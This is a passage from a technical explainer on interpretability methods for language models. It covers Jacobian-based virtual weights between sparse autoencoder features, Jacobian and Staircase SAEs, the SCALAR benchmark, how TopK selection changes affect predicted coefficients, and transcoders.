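Software can compute the products in this formula without building J. In a forward derivative, the program carries the direction vᵢ through each operation of the block alongside the ordinary activations. The result is Jvᵢ, the response of the whole later activation to feature i. Multiplying it by E gives column i of W, which contains the feature's estimated effect on every later feature. In the example, Jvᵢ = (1, 2), so a later feature with the encoder vector (0, 1) would have a virtual weight of 2.

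To compute a backward derivative, the program instead starts with eⱼ and works back through the block to find how the later score depends on each coordinate of x. Multiplying the result by D gives row j of W, which contains the estimated effect of every earlier feature on that score. In the example, the backward derivative at (1, 0.5) is (1.5, 1.5), so an earlier feature with the decoder vector (0, 1) would also have a virtual weight of 1.5.

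One forward derivative shows how a plural-noun feature affects the features in the next layer. Finding which earlier features influence a late plural-verb feature takes one backward derivative. With 16 active features in each layer, 16 derivatives in either direction give all 256 connections between them. Forward derivatives have the advantage of also covering the inactive later features, some of which an intervention may switch on.

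The same column can also be used to predict the effects of other changes to the feature. Multiplying it by −fᵢ predicts the effect of removing the feature, and multiplying it by −fᵢ/2 predicts the effect of halving it. Adding the scaled columns of several features predicts the effect of removing them together. The linear prediction is less reliable for larger changes, and removing more features usually makes the change larger.

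Both directions should give the same value for any one connection. Li checked this for one pair of features, and the two results differed by about 0.01% of the largest value the vectors' lengths allow. Li attributes the difference to the model's single-precision attention calculation. Numerical error of this kind is far too small to explain a failure like the one at (1, −0.5).

### Influence across token positions

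So far, both features have been at the same position. Attention also lets a feature at one position influence features at later positions, so each pair of positions needs its own Jacobian. If Jₜₛ contains the derivatives of the later stream at position t with respect to the earlier stream at position s, the virtual weight is

Wⱼᵢ(t, s) = eⱼ · Jₜₛvᵢ

In a model that predicts the next token, this is zero whenever s comes after t, because attention looks only backwards.

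We can see what Jₜₛ contains by considering a single attention head. If we leave out normalisation, the head's output at position t is

Σₛ aₜₛ M xₛ

where aₜₛ is the attention weight from t to s, and M is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Changing a feature at position s affects this output in two ways. It changes the information that the head copies from s, which contributes aₜₛMvᵢ to the derivative. It can also change the attention weights, so that the head copies more from some positions and less from others.

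Suppose aₜₛ = 0.4 and eⱼ · Mvᵢ = 2. With the attention weights fixed, the virtual weight is 0.8. If the feature also causes the head to attend to position s, removing it makes the head copy less of everything else at that position. The full derivative includes this additional effect to first order.

Some methods deliberately leave out influence that works by changing attention weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) follows Ameisen and colleagues in computing the Jacobian on a modified run of the model, in which the nonlinear parts of normalisation, attention and the MLPs stay fixed at their values for the input. Everything between the two features is then linear, so the estimates are exact for the modified model. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, so the formula adds up a term for each layer that the earlier feature writes to. Leaving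 out changes in attention weights could matter a lot for some features, since the features that Liu and Deng selected strongly affected attention.

Li makes a different simplification, computing derivatives for one position at a time while holding the keys and values from earlier positions fixed. A change to the feature can still alter how its position attends to earlier ones, but the estimates leave out its effects on later positions.

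The full Jacobian across all positions is usually too large to store. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) calculate in *SCALAR* that for a self-attention layer of GPT-2 Small with 1,024 positions, it would have about 600 billion entries and take up 2.25 terabytes. Forward and backward derivatives avoid storing it. A forward derivative from vᵢ at one position gives the response at every later position, and a backward derivative from eⱼ gives the effect of every earlier position on that score.

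### Jacobian SAEs

Even for a single layer at a single position, W may be hard to interpret. If 32 features are active on each side of an MLP, there are 1,024 connections between them, and ordinary SAE training does not encourage most of these to be small. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore train the SAEs so that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

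They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. The MLP computes

y = W_out φ(z) + b_out, with z = W_in x + b_in

where z contains the input to each neuron and φ is the activation function. Differentiating this gives a simple formula for the virtual weights:

W = E W_out diag(φ′(z)) W_in D

The matrix diag(φ′(z)) has the slope of each neuron's activation function on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Written out for one pair of features, the formula is a sum over neurons:

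Wⱼᵢ = Σₙ (eⱼ · oₙ) φ′(zₙ) (rₙ · vᵢ)

The vector rₙ holds the neuron's input weights and oₙ its output weights. The last factor is how strongly feature i drives the neuron, the middle factor is how much the neuron responds on this input, and the first factor is how strongly the neuron's output affects feature j. In the worked example, the only neuron has r = (1, 1) and o = (0, 2), so at (1, 0.5) the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. This matches the part of the virtual weight that came from the neuron. The direct effect of 0.5 is missing because Farnik and colleagues' SAEs describe only the MLP's input and output, not the residual stream that bypasses it.

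The formula matters because training needs these weights for every batch. With 1,000 tokens in a batch and about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobians would have around a trillion entries in total. Farnik and colleagues keep only the entries between active features, which reduces the number about a millionfold. They build this restriction into the function they differentiate by applying the TopK rule to the input coefficients a second time. This leaves the coefficients unchanged but sets the derivatives for inactive features to zero. Computing the remaining entries takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need a backward pass for each active output feature.

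The training loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Wⱼᵢ|

where MSE is the mean squared error, x̂ and ŷ are the two reconstructions, and k is the number of active features in each SAE. The last term is λ times the average size of the connections between active features. Penalising absolute values tends to push many weights close to zero while leaving a few large ones. If λ is zero, the result is a pair of ordinary SAEs.

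Farnik and colleagues first trained the second SAE on the MLP's outputs for x̂, the first SAE's reconstruction of the MLP input x. This made training unstable, because the second SAE's data changed whenever the first SAE did. They switched to running the MLP on x itself, so both SAEs learn from activations that actually occur in the model.

### What the penalty costs

The extra computation is small. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9%.

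The SAEs behave like ordinary ones when λ is small, but as it gets large the reconstructions get worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not know why the input SAE is mostly unaffected. They found a useful middle range, around 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M, where the connections were much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. Automated scores of how well a written description predicts a feature's activity were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

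Training could reduce a penalty on the size of the weights by shrinking all of them equally, which would not make the connections any easier to interpret. To check for this, Farnik and colleagues compared norms of the Jacobian that depend on all its entries with norms that depend mostly on the largest few. Uniform shrinking would lower both kinds at about the same rate. They found that the norms that depend on all the entries fell, while those dominated by the largest stayed roughly constant. There was some shrinking, but most of the change came from influence becoming concentrated in fewer connections.

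Farnik and colleagues also repeated the training on a model whose weights they had reset to random values. This control matters because, as they note, earlier work found that ordinary SAEs receive similar automated interpretability scores on trained and random models. With the penalty, connections were substantially sparser in the trained model than in the random one. Without it, they were still sparser in the trained model, but the difference was fairly small. The penalty therefore had a larger effect on the trained model. The small difference without the penalty suggests that ordinary SAEs pick up only a little of whatever makes sparse connections possible in a trained network.

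The control shows that the sparsity depends on something the model learned. But some of the remaining connections may not be steps in the model's computation, because the penalty also changes which features the SAEs find.

Some of the strongest connections are easy to interpret. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, one input feature and one output feature are both active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. In one example, the maximum virtual weight was 0.40, the maximum input coefficient was 19.4 and the maximum output coefficient was 6.2. If these three maxima come from the same token, removing the input feature should lower the output feature's encoder score by about 7.7, more than enough to switch it off.

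We can't find such connections just by looking for features that are strongly active together. In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, the correlations between virtual weights and the coefficients of the features they connect were mostly around 0.1.

### How linear are the connections?

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but researchers usually want to remove a feature entirely. Farnik and colleagues tested whether the derivatives of Jacobian SAEs stay accurate for larger changes. They varied one input coefficient while keeping the others fixed, and recorded the coefficient of one active output feature. The input coefficient always ranged from 0 to at least 5. The median coefficient was 2.5, so this range covered both removing a typical feature and doubling it.

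Of the 10,000 functions examined this way, 88% were linear. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is flat below a threshold and linear above it. Only 2% had neither shape, and most of these curved gently.

Another test compared the size of the derivative with the size of the change in the output coefficient when 1 was subtracted from the input coefficient. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. A closer study of the exceptions used 10,000 pairs in layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The derivative was accurate for 97.5% of these pairs. For another 2.1%, the derivative was close to zero but the output changed a lot, and the remaining 0.4% were scattered outliers.

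The two sets of figures are compatible. A function with a threshold still follows its derivative as long as the change does not cross the threshold, so when the input changes by 1, far fewer than 10% of pairs should fail. Most of the failures occurred because the input coefficient was just above the point where the TopK rule stops selecting the output feature. Subtracting 1 took it below that point, and the output coefficient fell to zero.

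Most pairs of active features are barely connected, however, which makes the high percentages less impressive. In the same layer of Pythia-410M, the median pair's virtual weight had an average size of about 0.0007. Subtracting 1 from the input feature should therefore change the output by less than a thousandth, and a prediction of almost no change is easy to get right. The strongest connections, with weights near 0.4, are a tiny minority of the sample. A separate accuracy figure for strong connections would be more useful, because those are the ones researchers study.

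The test also changes only one feature at a time, but a function can be linear in each coefficient separately without being linear in both together. For example, suppose the output is f₁f₂ and both coefficients are 1. Each derivative is then 1, so adding the two predictions gives a change of −2 when we remove both features, while the true change is −1.

Farnik and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how much a virtual weight varies between inputs. For each pair of features in Pythia-70M, they computed the average size of the weight and its standard deviation across tokens. The medians across pairs were 0.0087 and 0.0022, so the variation was about a quarter of the average size. In Pythia-410M, the ratio was closer to two fifths. This suggests an average weight would be a reasonable guide for many pairs within one MLP. But the median pair was active together on only two to six tokens,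 depending on the model, which is too few to measure the variation well.

The method covers one MLP at a time, and its formula applies to MLPs like those in GPT-2. Most recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron activations together. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending the method to gated MLPs will be fairly easy. Transcoders are another way to break up an MLP.

### Measuring sparsity by cutting connections

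Counting small derivatives is an imperfect way to measure sparsity. A weight of 0.01 has little effect if the earlier coefficient is 1 but a large effect if it is 100, and the effects of many small connections can add up. SCALAR, a benchmark that Fillingham and colleagues propose, measures how quickly a model's predictions get worse as a researcher cuts the connections between two SAEs.

Fillingham and colleagues first rank the connections. They use integrated gradients with five steps, moving all the earlier coefficients together from zero to their actual values. They repeat this at 576 points in the training data and take the root mean square of the results, which gives each connection a single score for all inputs.

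They then keep the n highest-ranked connections and recompute each later feature separately. For each one, they zero the earlier features that no longer connect to it, decode the rest, and run the model up to the later SAE to get its new coefficient. Later features without connections stay at zero. They then decode all the later coefficients and run the rest of the model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the resulting predictions are from those of the original model, and is zero when they are identical. The absolute SCALAR score is the area under the curve of this divergence plotted against n. A low score means relatively few connections are enough to preserve the model's behaviour. The relative score is this area divided by the number of possible connections.

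This intervention is much more drastic than zeroing one feature because it removes many features at once and discards the reconstruction error at both layers. The score therefore reflects the quality of the SAEs as well as the sparsity of their connections. The score also gives little weight to the small circuits that people can read. In the main experiments, n runs up to 262,144, and the first 2,600 connections make up only 1% of that range.

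Most of the experiments use a toy model with 216,000 parameters and four layers, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. Fillingham and colleagues replaced its normalisation layers with a function that treats each coordinate of the stream separately. This let them extend Farnik and colleagues' formula to include the residual stream:

W = E (I + W_out diag(φ′(z)) W_in diag(h′(x))) D

where h is the replacement for normalisation. The identity matrix gives the direct effect, and the other term gives the effect through the MLP. Ordinary normalisation makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate, which would make the formula too expensive to use during training.

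### Staircase SAEs

Some connections between separately trained SAEs exist only because the dictionaries divide the same information differently. If one dictionary has a single feature for plural nouns and the next has five more specific ones, the first feature will connect to all five even if the layer in between only passes the information on.

Fillingham and colleagues designed Staircase SAEs to reduce this duplication. All the SAEs share one large encoder matrix and one large decoder matrix, both divided into equal blocks of features. The first SAE uses only the first block, the second uses the first two, and so on. Information that persists through the model can then keep the same feature in every layer. Each SAE has its own constants, so it can switch off earlier features it does not need. Because the weights are shared, Staircase SAEs have only about 1.5% more parameters than separate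 SAEs.

At any given layer, 55–75% of the SAE's active features were reused from earlier blocks. This reuse depended on letting every layer adjust all the weights it uses. When Fillingham and colleagues let each layer train only its own block, the SAEs rarely used earlier features and performed worse than ordinary SAEs.

### The SCALAR scores

Fillingham and colleagues report a total improvement over ordinary TopK SAEs for each design, but these totals contain an arithmetic error. The scores for the first two layers are in units of 10⁴ and those for the last two are in units of 10⁵, and the published totals match only if we add the numbers as though the units were the same. Converting the units first changes the results considerably:

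| Comparison with TopK SAEs in the toy model | Published total | Total with units converted |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian SAEs, MLP only | 8.5% lower | about 1% lower |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP with residual stream, absolute | 19.2% lower | 3% lower |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP with residual stream, relative | 59.7% lower | 52% lower |
| Staircase SAEs, whole transformer block, absolute | 29.5% higher | 64% higher |
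| Staircase SAEs, whole transformer block, relative | 63.2% lower | 72% lower |

Lower scores are better, so the advantage of Jacobian SAEs almost disappears. They did better in the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues also chose the best nonzero λ for each layer using the SCALAR score itself, which favours the Jacobian SAEs in this comparison.

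The penalty did make the connections sparser, but this came with worse reconstructions, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the main score. Fillingham and colleagues also compared the cut-down circuits with the uncut pair of SAEs instead of the original model, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstruction. By this measure, the penalty lowered the score in the second layer from 42,200 to as little as 8,100, and in the third from 102,700 to 9,500. Even these lower scores should be read with some caution, because a circuit that carries less information is easier to reproduce with few connections.

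The case for Staircase SAEs rests on their lower relative score, but most of that reduction comes from dividing the area under the curve by the number of possible connections. A Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair around an MLP, and 2 to 20 times as many around a whole transformer block, depending on the layer. If the area under the curve stayed the same, doubling the number of possible connections would lower the relative score by 50%. The measured reduction around the MLP is only slightly larger, at 52%.

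The curves also stop at 262,144 connections for both designs, which covers every possible connection for a TopK pair but only between a twentieth and a half of them for a Staircase pair. The relative score for a Staircase pair therefore divides by a total that includes connections the curve never reached. The absolute score is the better guide for finding the smallest circuit that preserves the model's predictions, and TopK SAEs around a whole transformer block score better on it in every layer except the first.

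Fillingham and colleagues repeated the comparison around three MLPs in GPT-2 Small. Staircase SAEs had a relative score 38.7% lower than TopK SAEs but an absolute score 22.6% higher. These results come from only three prompts, and the curves stop at a million connections, less than 0.2% of the 604 million possible between two TopK SAEs. Dividing the areas by a million gives an average KL divergence of about 6 to 10. If the units are nats, as is usual, predictions this far off are about as bad as guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. The experiment mostly compares circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour, so we can't tell which design would need fewer connections to do so.

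Sharing features between layers did not seem to make them harder to understand. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 features of each type from GPT-2 Small, human judges preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

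## How accurate is the estimate one layer later?

Virtual weights predict encoder scores, but researchers who intervene on a feature usually also want to know how the coefficients of later features change, that is, which features switch on or off and how strongly the others respond. With a TopK SAE, accurate score predictions can still give poor coefficient predictions. The most detailed measurements of this problem come from a single-author preprint by Li, and no independent group appears to have replicated them yet.

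### Two sources of error

The predicted scores can be wrong because the layer's derivatives change as the activation moves (curvature), as they did when the neuron switched off at (1, −0.5) in the worked example. Even if the scores are exact, the predicted coefficients will be wrong if the researcher assumes the active set is fixed and a feature enters or leaves it.

Suppose the later SAE keeps k = 2 features, and its three highest-scoring features are A, B and C. Zeroing an earlier feature changes their scores by −0.05, −0.04 and +0.01, and the virtual weights predict all three changes exactly.

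| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Score after | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Coefficient before | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Coefficient after | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Predicted coefficient, old selection | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0 |

C now has a higher score than B, so it takes B's place. The coefficients really change by (−0.05, −0.42, +0.41), but a prediction that keeps the old selection gives (−0.05, −0.04, 0). Li measures the size of such a mistake with the relative coefficient error:

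‖Δf̂ − Δf‖ / ‖Δf‖

Here Δf is the vector of true changes in all the later coefficients, and Δf̂ is the vector of predicted changes. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change has an error of 1. In the example the error is 0.559 / 0.589, or about 0.95, so the prediction is hardly better than predicting no change, even though every score was correct.

Li calls the usual method the standard graph. It adds the predicted score changes to the coefficients of the features that were active before the intervention, and leaves all others at zero:

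f̂ⱼ = fⱼ + WⱼᵢΔfᵢ if j was active, and 0 otherwise

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every encoder score and then applies the TopK rule again:

f̂ = TopK(p + Δp̂), with Δp̂ⱼ = WⱼᵢΔfᵢ

In the example, the margin graph gives the correct coefficients.

### How often the active set changes

Li tested both graphs on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each consisting of an SAE and the SAE one block later. Four pairs are for Pythia-70M, including one for the version trained on deduplicated text, and the fifth is for Pythia-160M. Li also tested a public pair of ReLU SAEs and eight TopK pairs trained for the study.

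Li intervened at 512 positions, each in a different stretch of text. At each position, Li multiplied the coefficient of one active feature at a time by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, then reran the next block to get the exact new coefficients. For an SAE with 16 active features, this gives 8,192 interventions for each multiplier.

Zeroing a feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases on the five public TopK pairs. Halving its coefficient did so in 56–71% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth in 19–25%. When the active set changed in the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, other features replaced about two of the 16 on average.

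When a zeroing changed the active set, the few features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared length of Δf. Their coefficients typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their encoder scores.

Small interventions can have this effect because many features have scores close to the cutoff. Before any intervention, the highest-scoring inactive feature was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below it. For comparison, activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M are on average about 13 units from their mean.

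Other evidence suggests that closeness to the cutoff matters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features that are active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. In a TopK SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features in the group nearest the cutoff became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. They also found that small gaps between the last active feature and the next one become more common as k grows. The gap was below 0.01 in 10% of their examples with k = 32 and in 54% with k = 128.

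This suggests Li's selection changes might be even more common in SAEs with more active features. However, a paraphrase changes the whole text, so the experiment does not show what happens when a researcher removes one feature. Huang and colleagues also did not test predictions from virtual weights.

### Margins

A feature's margin is the distance its own score would have to move, with all other scores fixed, for the feature to enter or leave the active set. If θₖ is the kth largest score and θₖ₊₁ the next largest, the margin is

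μⱼ = pⱼ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if j is active

μⱼ = pⱼ − max(θₖ, 0) if j is inactive

Active features have positive margins and inactive features have negative ones. In the example, the margins of A, B and C are 0.10, 0.02 and −0.02.

C's score rose by only 0.01, less than the 0.02 it needed to reach the old cutoff, but C still entered the active set because B's score fell at the same time. A researcher therefore can't predict the new active set by comparing each feature's score with the old cutoff. In the example, doing so would correctly remove B but fail to add C, giving an error of 0.70.

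Li tested this shortcut on the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. Across all three multipliers, its median error was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from re-ranking the features.

Combining the margin with the predicted change identifies the features that enter much better than using either alone. Li tested several ways of picking these features, given the true number that entered. Ranking inactive features by their predicted new scores, which uses both quantities, was right 85% of the time. Choosing the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase was right only 2.6% of the time, presumably because most of them start far below the cutoff.

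### How much selecting again helps

Li proves that the margin graph is exact when the block is affine along the intervention. Let δ = Δfᵢvᵢ be the change that the intervention makes to the residual stream. The condition is

F(x + tδ) = F(x) + tJδ for all t from 0 to 1

If the later activation moves in a straight line at a constant rate as the researcher gradually applies the change, and no two scores tie, then the predicted scores are exact, so the TopK rule gives exact coefficients. Any error in the margin graph must therefore come from curvature.

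The standard graph can have a large error even on an affine block. Its relative error is at least √s, where s is the share of ‖Δf‖² that belongs to features entering the active set. In the example, s is 0.48, so the error is at least 0.70. On the public TopK pairs, s averaged 0.33–0.39 when the active set changed, so the minimum error was about 0.6.

This table gives the median errors after zeroing one feature:

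| SAE pair | Active set changed | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M deduplicated, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU SAEs, same model and layers | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |
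| Li's own TopK SAEs, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |

The standard graph is almost as inaccurate in every TopK pair as in the example with A, B and C. It is much more accurate with ReLU SAEs. Features in the ReLU pair also switch on and off often, but their coefficients pass through zero gradually, so the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

The ReLU SAEs differ from the TopK SAEs in more than their activation function, however. A different group trained them, with different software and less data. They also have about 87 active features per position instead of 16, so removing one feature is probably a smaller intervention. The jump in TopK coefficients is a mathematical fact, but these differences may account for part of the gap between 0.794 and 0.075.

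Li did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs. The coefficients in these SAEs also jump, so we expect a similar problem. But their thresholds are fixed, so a feature could not become active just because another one fell, which is how C became active in the example.

The median errors make the standard graph look more accurate for mild interventions than it is. When Li reduced a coefficient by a tenth, the median errors in the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4 were only 0.017 and 0.010. But only about a fifth of these interventions changed the active set, so the medians mainly reflect the interventions that didn't, and the predictions for those that did may still be poor.

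### How much error comes from curvature

We can see the relative importance of the two sources of error by correcting them separately. One correction for curvature, which Kramár and colleagues proposed for saturated attention, recomputes the attention weights exactly after the intervention and uses derivatives for the rest of the block. Li applied it to the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, with and without selecting again. These are the median errors after zeroing one feature:

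| | Old selection | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives only | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Attention weights recomputed | 0.731 | 0.072 |

Correcting the predicted scores makes almost no difference if the researcher keeps the old selection, but it removes about two fifths of the remaining error if the researcher selects again. Integrated gradients with five steps remove nearly all of that error. With a new selection, their median error across the three multipliers was about 0.00003, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

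The virtual weights predict the encoder scores quite well. Li also calculated the relative error for scores instead of coefficients. The median error after zeroing one feature was 3–6% on the public TopK pairs, excluding the largest 2–18% of interventions in each pair. A researcher who only needs the scores can therefore use the ordinary linear estimate for most single features, at least in these small models when the target layer is one block later.

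Li also proves a limit on how wrong the scores can be. The derivation starts from the exact error in the later activation:

F(x + δ) − F(x) − Jδ = ∫₀¹ (J(x + tδ) − J(x)) δ dt

The Jacobian at the starting point is J(x), or J for short. Suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of distance along the path, so that

‖J(x + tδ) − J(x)‖ ≤ L t ‖δ‖

The integral is then at most ½L‖δ‖² in length. The later encoder multiplies this error by eⱼ, so the predicted score of feature j can be wrong by at most

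βⱼ = ½ L ‖eⱼ‖ ‖δ‖²

Doubling the size of the intervention therefore makes the largest possible error four times as big, in agreement with Zhang and Wang's formula.

We can also use the bound to determine when to trust the predicted active set. Feature j is certain to be active or inactive as predicted if the absolute value of its predicted margin exceeds βⱼ plus the largest β among the features on the other side of the cutoff. The combined error of the feature and its closest rival is then too small for them to change places.

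Nobody knows L in practice, so Li estimated it separately for each intervention from the Jacobians at the start, middle and end of the path, and also set a limit on the size of the intervention. This check accepted 59–87% of the predictions across the three multipliers, and none of the 668 million accepted predictions was wrong.

Most of those predictions were easy, since nearly all of an SAE's features are inactive before and after any intervention. Among features that the margin graph predicted would be active after a zeroing, the check accepted only 6–29% on the public pairs. The check also has little practical use, because computing the Jacobian at the end of the path involves evaluating the block on the changed activation, which already gives the exact coefficients.

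### Removing several features

Curvature matters more when a researcher removes several features together. Li stored each feature's predicted score changes, added them up, and selected again. These are the median errors for the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4:

| Features removed | Standard graph | Margin graph | Integrated gradients, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
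| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.124 |

The margin graph loses most of its advantage by the time eight features are removed, and does worse than the standard graph when 16 are removed. In this pair, removing 16 features removes every active feature at the position, leaving only the SAE's constant vector and ε, which is far from the activation where Li took the derivatives.

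Integrated gradients works, which shows that the problem is in the derivatives and not in selecting features again. Five steps were enough for up to eight features, and ten steps reduced the error for 16 features from 0.124 to 0.019. On Li's own SAEs, which keep 32 features, the margin graph still did better than the standard graph when 16 were removed (0.458 versus 0.551).

### Computation time

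Exact recomputation is hard to beat over a single block. In Li's test of 48 interventions on an A100, it was 3.5 times as fast as the margin graph. The margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and the standard graph took 10.2, so selecting again added little time. Nearly all of the time went into computing the derivatives.

The margin graph can reuse its derivatives for any number of interventions at the same position, so with enough interventions it should become faster than exact computation. On the A100, it was still slower at 768 interventions, taking 12.4 milliseconds compared with 6.5 for exact computation. On an Apple M4, a much slower processor for this work, it was faster at 192 interventions, taking 41 milliseconds compared with 58.

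Two other approximations were more accurate than the margin graph for the same 48 interventions. On the A100, integrated gradients with five steps took 10.7 milliseconds and was about a thousand times more accurate. Recomputing the attention weights and selecting again took 6.7 milliseconds.

Li therefore recommends that anyone who only needs the new coefficients recompute them exactly. These timings are for one block of a very small model, and exact effects on more distant features take longer to compute.

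### Do better coefficients predict the model's output?

Li also found that the margin graph's coefficients predicted an intervention's effect on the model's output less accurately than the standard graph's did. The test used 200 prompts, such as "The author near the cabinets", in which a singular subject comes before a plural noun or a plural subject before a singular one. Li measured the output as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

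For each intervention at layer 3, Li patched the predicted coefficients into the model at layer 4, kept ε at its value from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers. Li then compared the resulting change in the output measure with the change the intervention actually caused. Excluding interventions with very small effects left 4,893.

| Coefficients patched in at layer 4 | Mean error in the output measure |
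|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| Old coefficients, predicting no change | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Both the margin graph's coefficients and the exact coefficients did worse than predicting no change, so the main cause is combining new coefficients with the old ε, not errors in the margin graph's predictions.

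We can see why by returning to A, B and C. Suppose their decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, their encoder vectors are the same, and the activation contains nothing else. The activation then has three coordinates, one for each feature:

| | Activation | Part from active features | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.50, 0.42, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.42, 0) | (0, 0, 0.40) |
| After | (0.45, 0.38, 0.41) | (0.45, 0, 0.41) | (0, 0.38, 0) |

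The intervention hardly changes the activation. Before the intervention, C is inactive, so C's share of the activation is in ε. Afterwards, C is active and B's share is in ε instead. The part from active features changes by 0.59 in length, but the change in ε cancels most of that, so the whole activation changes by only 0.06.

If we patch in the exact new coefficients but keep the old ε, we get (0.45, 0, 0.81). This counts C twice and leaves out B. The standard graph's coefficients give (0.45, 0.38, 0.40), which is almost exactly right. The graph is wrong about which features are active, but that doesn't make the estimate worse here because the old ε fits the old selection.

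Real decoder vectors are not perpendicular, so the cancellation is less tidy, but Li found the same pattern. On the public TopK pairs, when the active set changed, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the whole activation. Li also proves a lower limit on its length. If one feature enters as another leaves, all decoder vectors have length 1, and at least k scores are positive before and after, the length is at least

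θₖ ‖v_in − v_out‖ − 3R

where v_in and v_out are the two decoder vectors and R is the largest change in any encoder score. In the example this comes to 0.44, and the true length is 0.59. As the intervention gets smaller, R shrinks but θₖ does not. A tiny intervention that makes two features change places will therefore produce a decoded change far larger than anything that happened in the model.

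Patching in new coefficients with an old ε is therefore a poor way to predict the output. When Li updated ε as well, the exact coefficients necessarily reproduced the intervention's effect, because the reconstruction and ε then add up to the true activation. A researcher can also skip the dictionary and use Jδ, the predicted change in the activation itself. Li found that this works much better, including for predictions across two blocks.

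The output test covers only one SAE pair and one task. Li planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence, but dropped it because Pythia-70M got only 44% of the trial prompts right. Li also did not repeat the test with ReLU SAEs, where entering and leaving features contribute very little to the decoded change. Even with those SAEs, the total decoded change was typically only 0.64 times as long as the change in the activation, with a cosine of 0.60 between them, so ε would still account for much of the effect.

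## How do transcoders simplify the calculation?

When an MLP lies between two SAEs, the virtual weights between their features change with the input, because the MLP's derivative does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP. Suppose patching on one input shows that this feature activates some feature after the MLP. We still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish surname feature has this effect on other inputs. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer, but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one of them.

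One solution is to use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP, with the transcoder's features serving as the neurons.

### Replacing an MLP with features

The earlier example with a single neuron shows why this helps. The block computed

F(x) = x + (0, 2) ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The virtual weight from feature i, with decoder vector (1, 0), to feature j, with encoder vector (0.5, 0.5), was 1.5 when the neuron was on and 0.5 when it was off. A transcoder could represent this MLP perfectly with one feature n that has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder vector (0, 2). There are now three connections, each of them the product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector:

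| Connection | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| i to n | (1, 1) · (1, 0) | 1 |
| n to j | (0.5, 0.5) · (0, 2) | 1 |
| i to j directly | (0.5, 0.5) · (1, 0) | 0.5 |

These weights don't depend on the input. The input matters only through the coefficients, which a researcher can record in one run of the model. At x = (1, 0.5), for example, feature n has a coefficient of 1.5 and adds 1.5 to the encoder score of j. At x = (1, −1.5), the encoder score of n is −0.5, so its coefficient is zero and it adds nothing to the score of j.

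### Separating the input from the weights

To derive the general formula, we start with the encoder score of feature j in a later transcoder:

pⱼ = eⱼ · x + cⱼ

Since layers only add to the residual stream x, an earlier MLP with output y contributes eⱼ · y to the score. If that MLP has an accurate transcoder, we can replace y with the transcoder's output:

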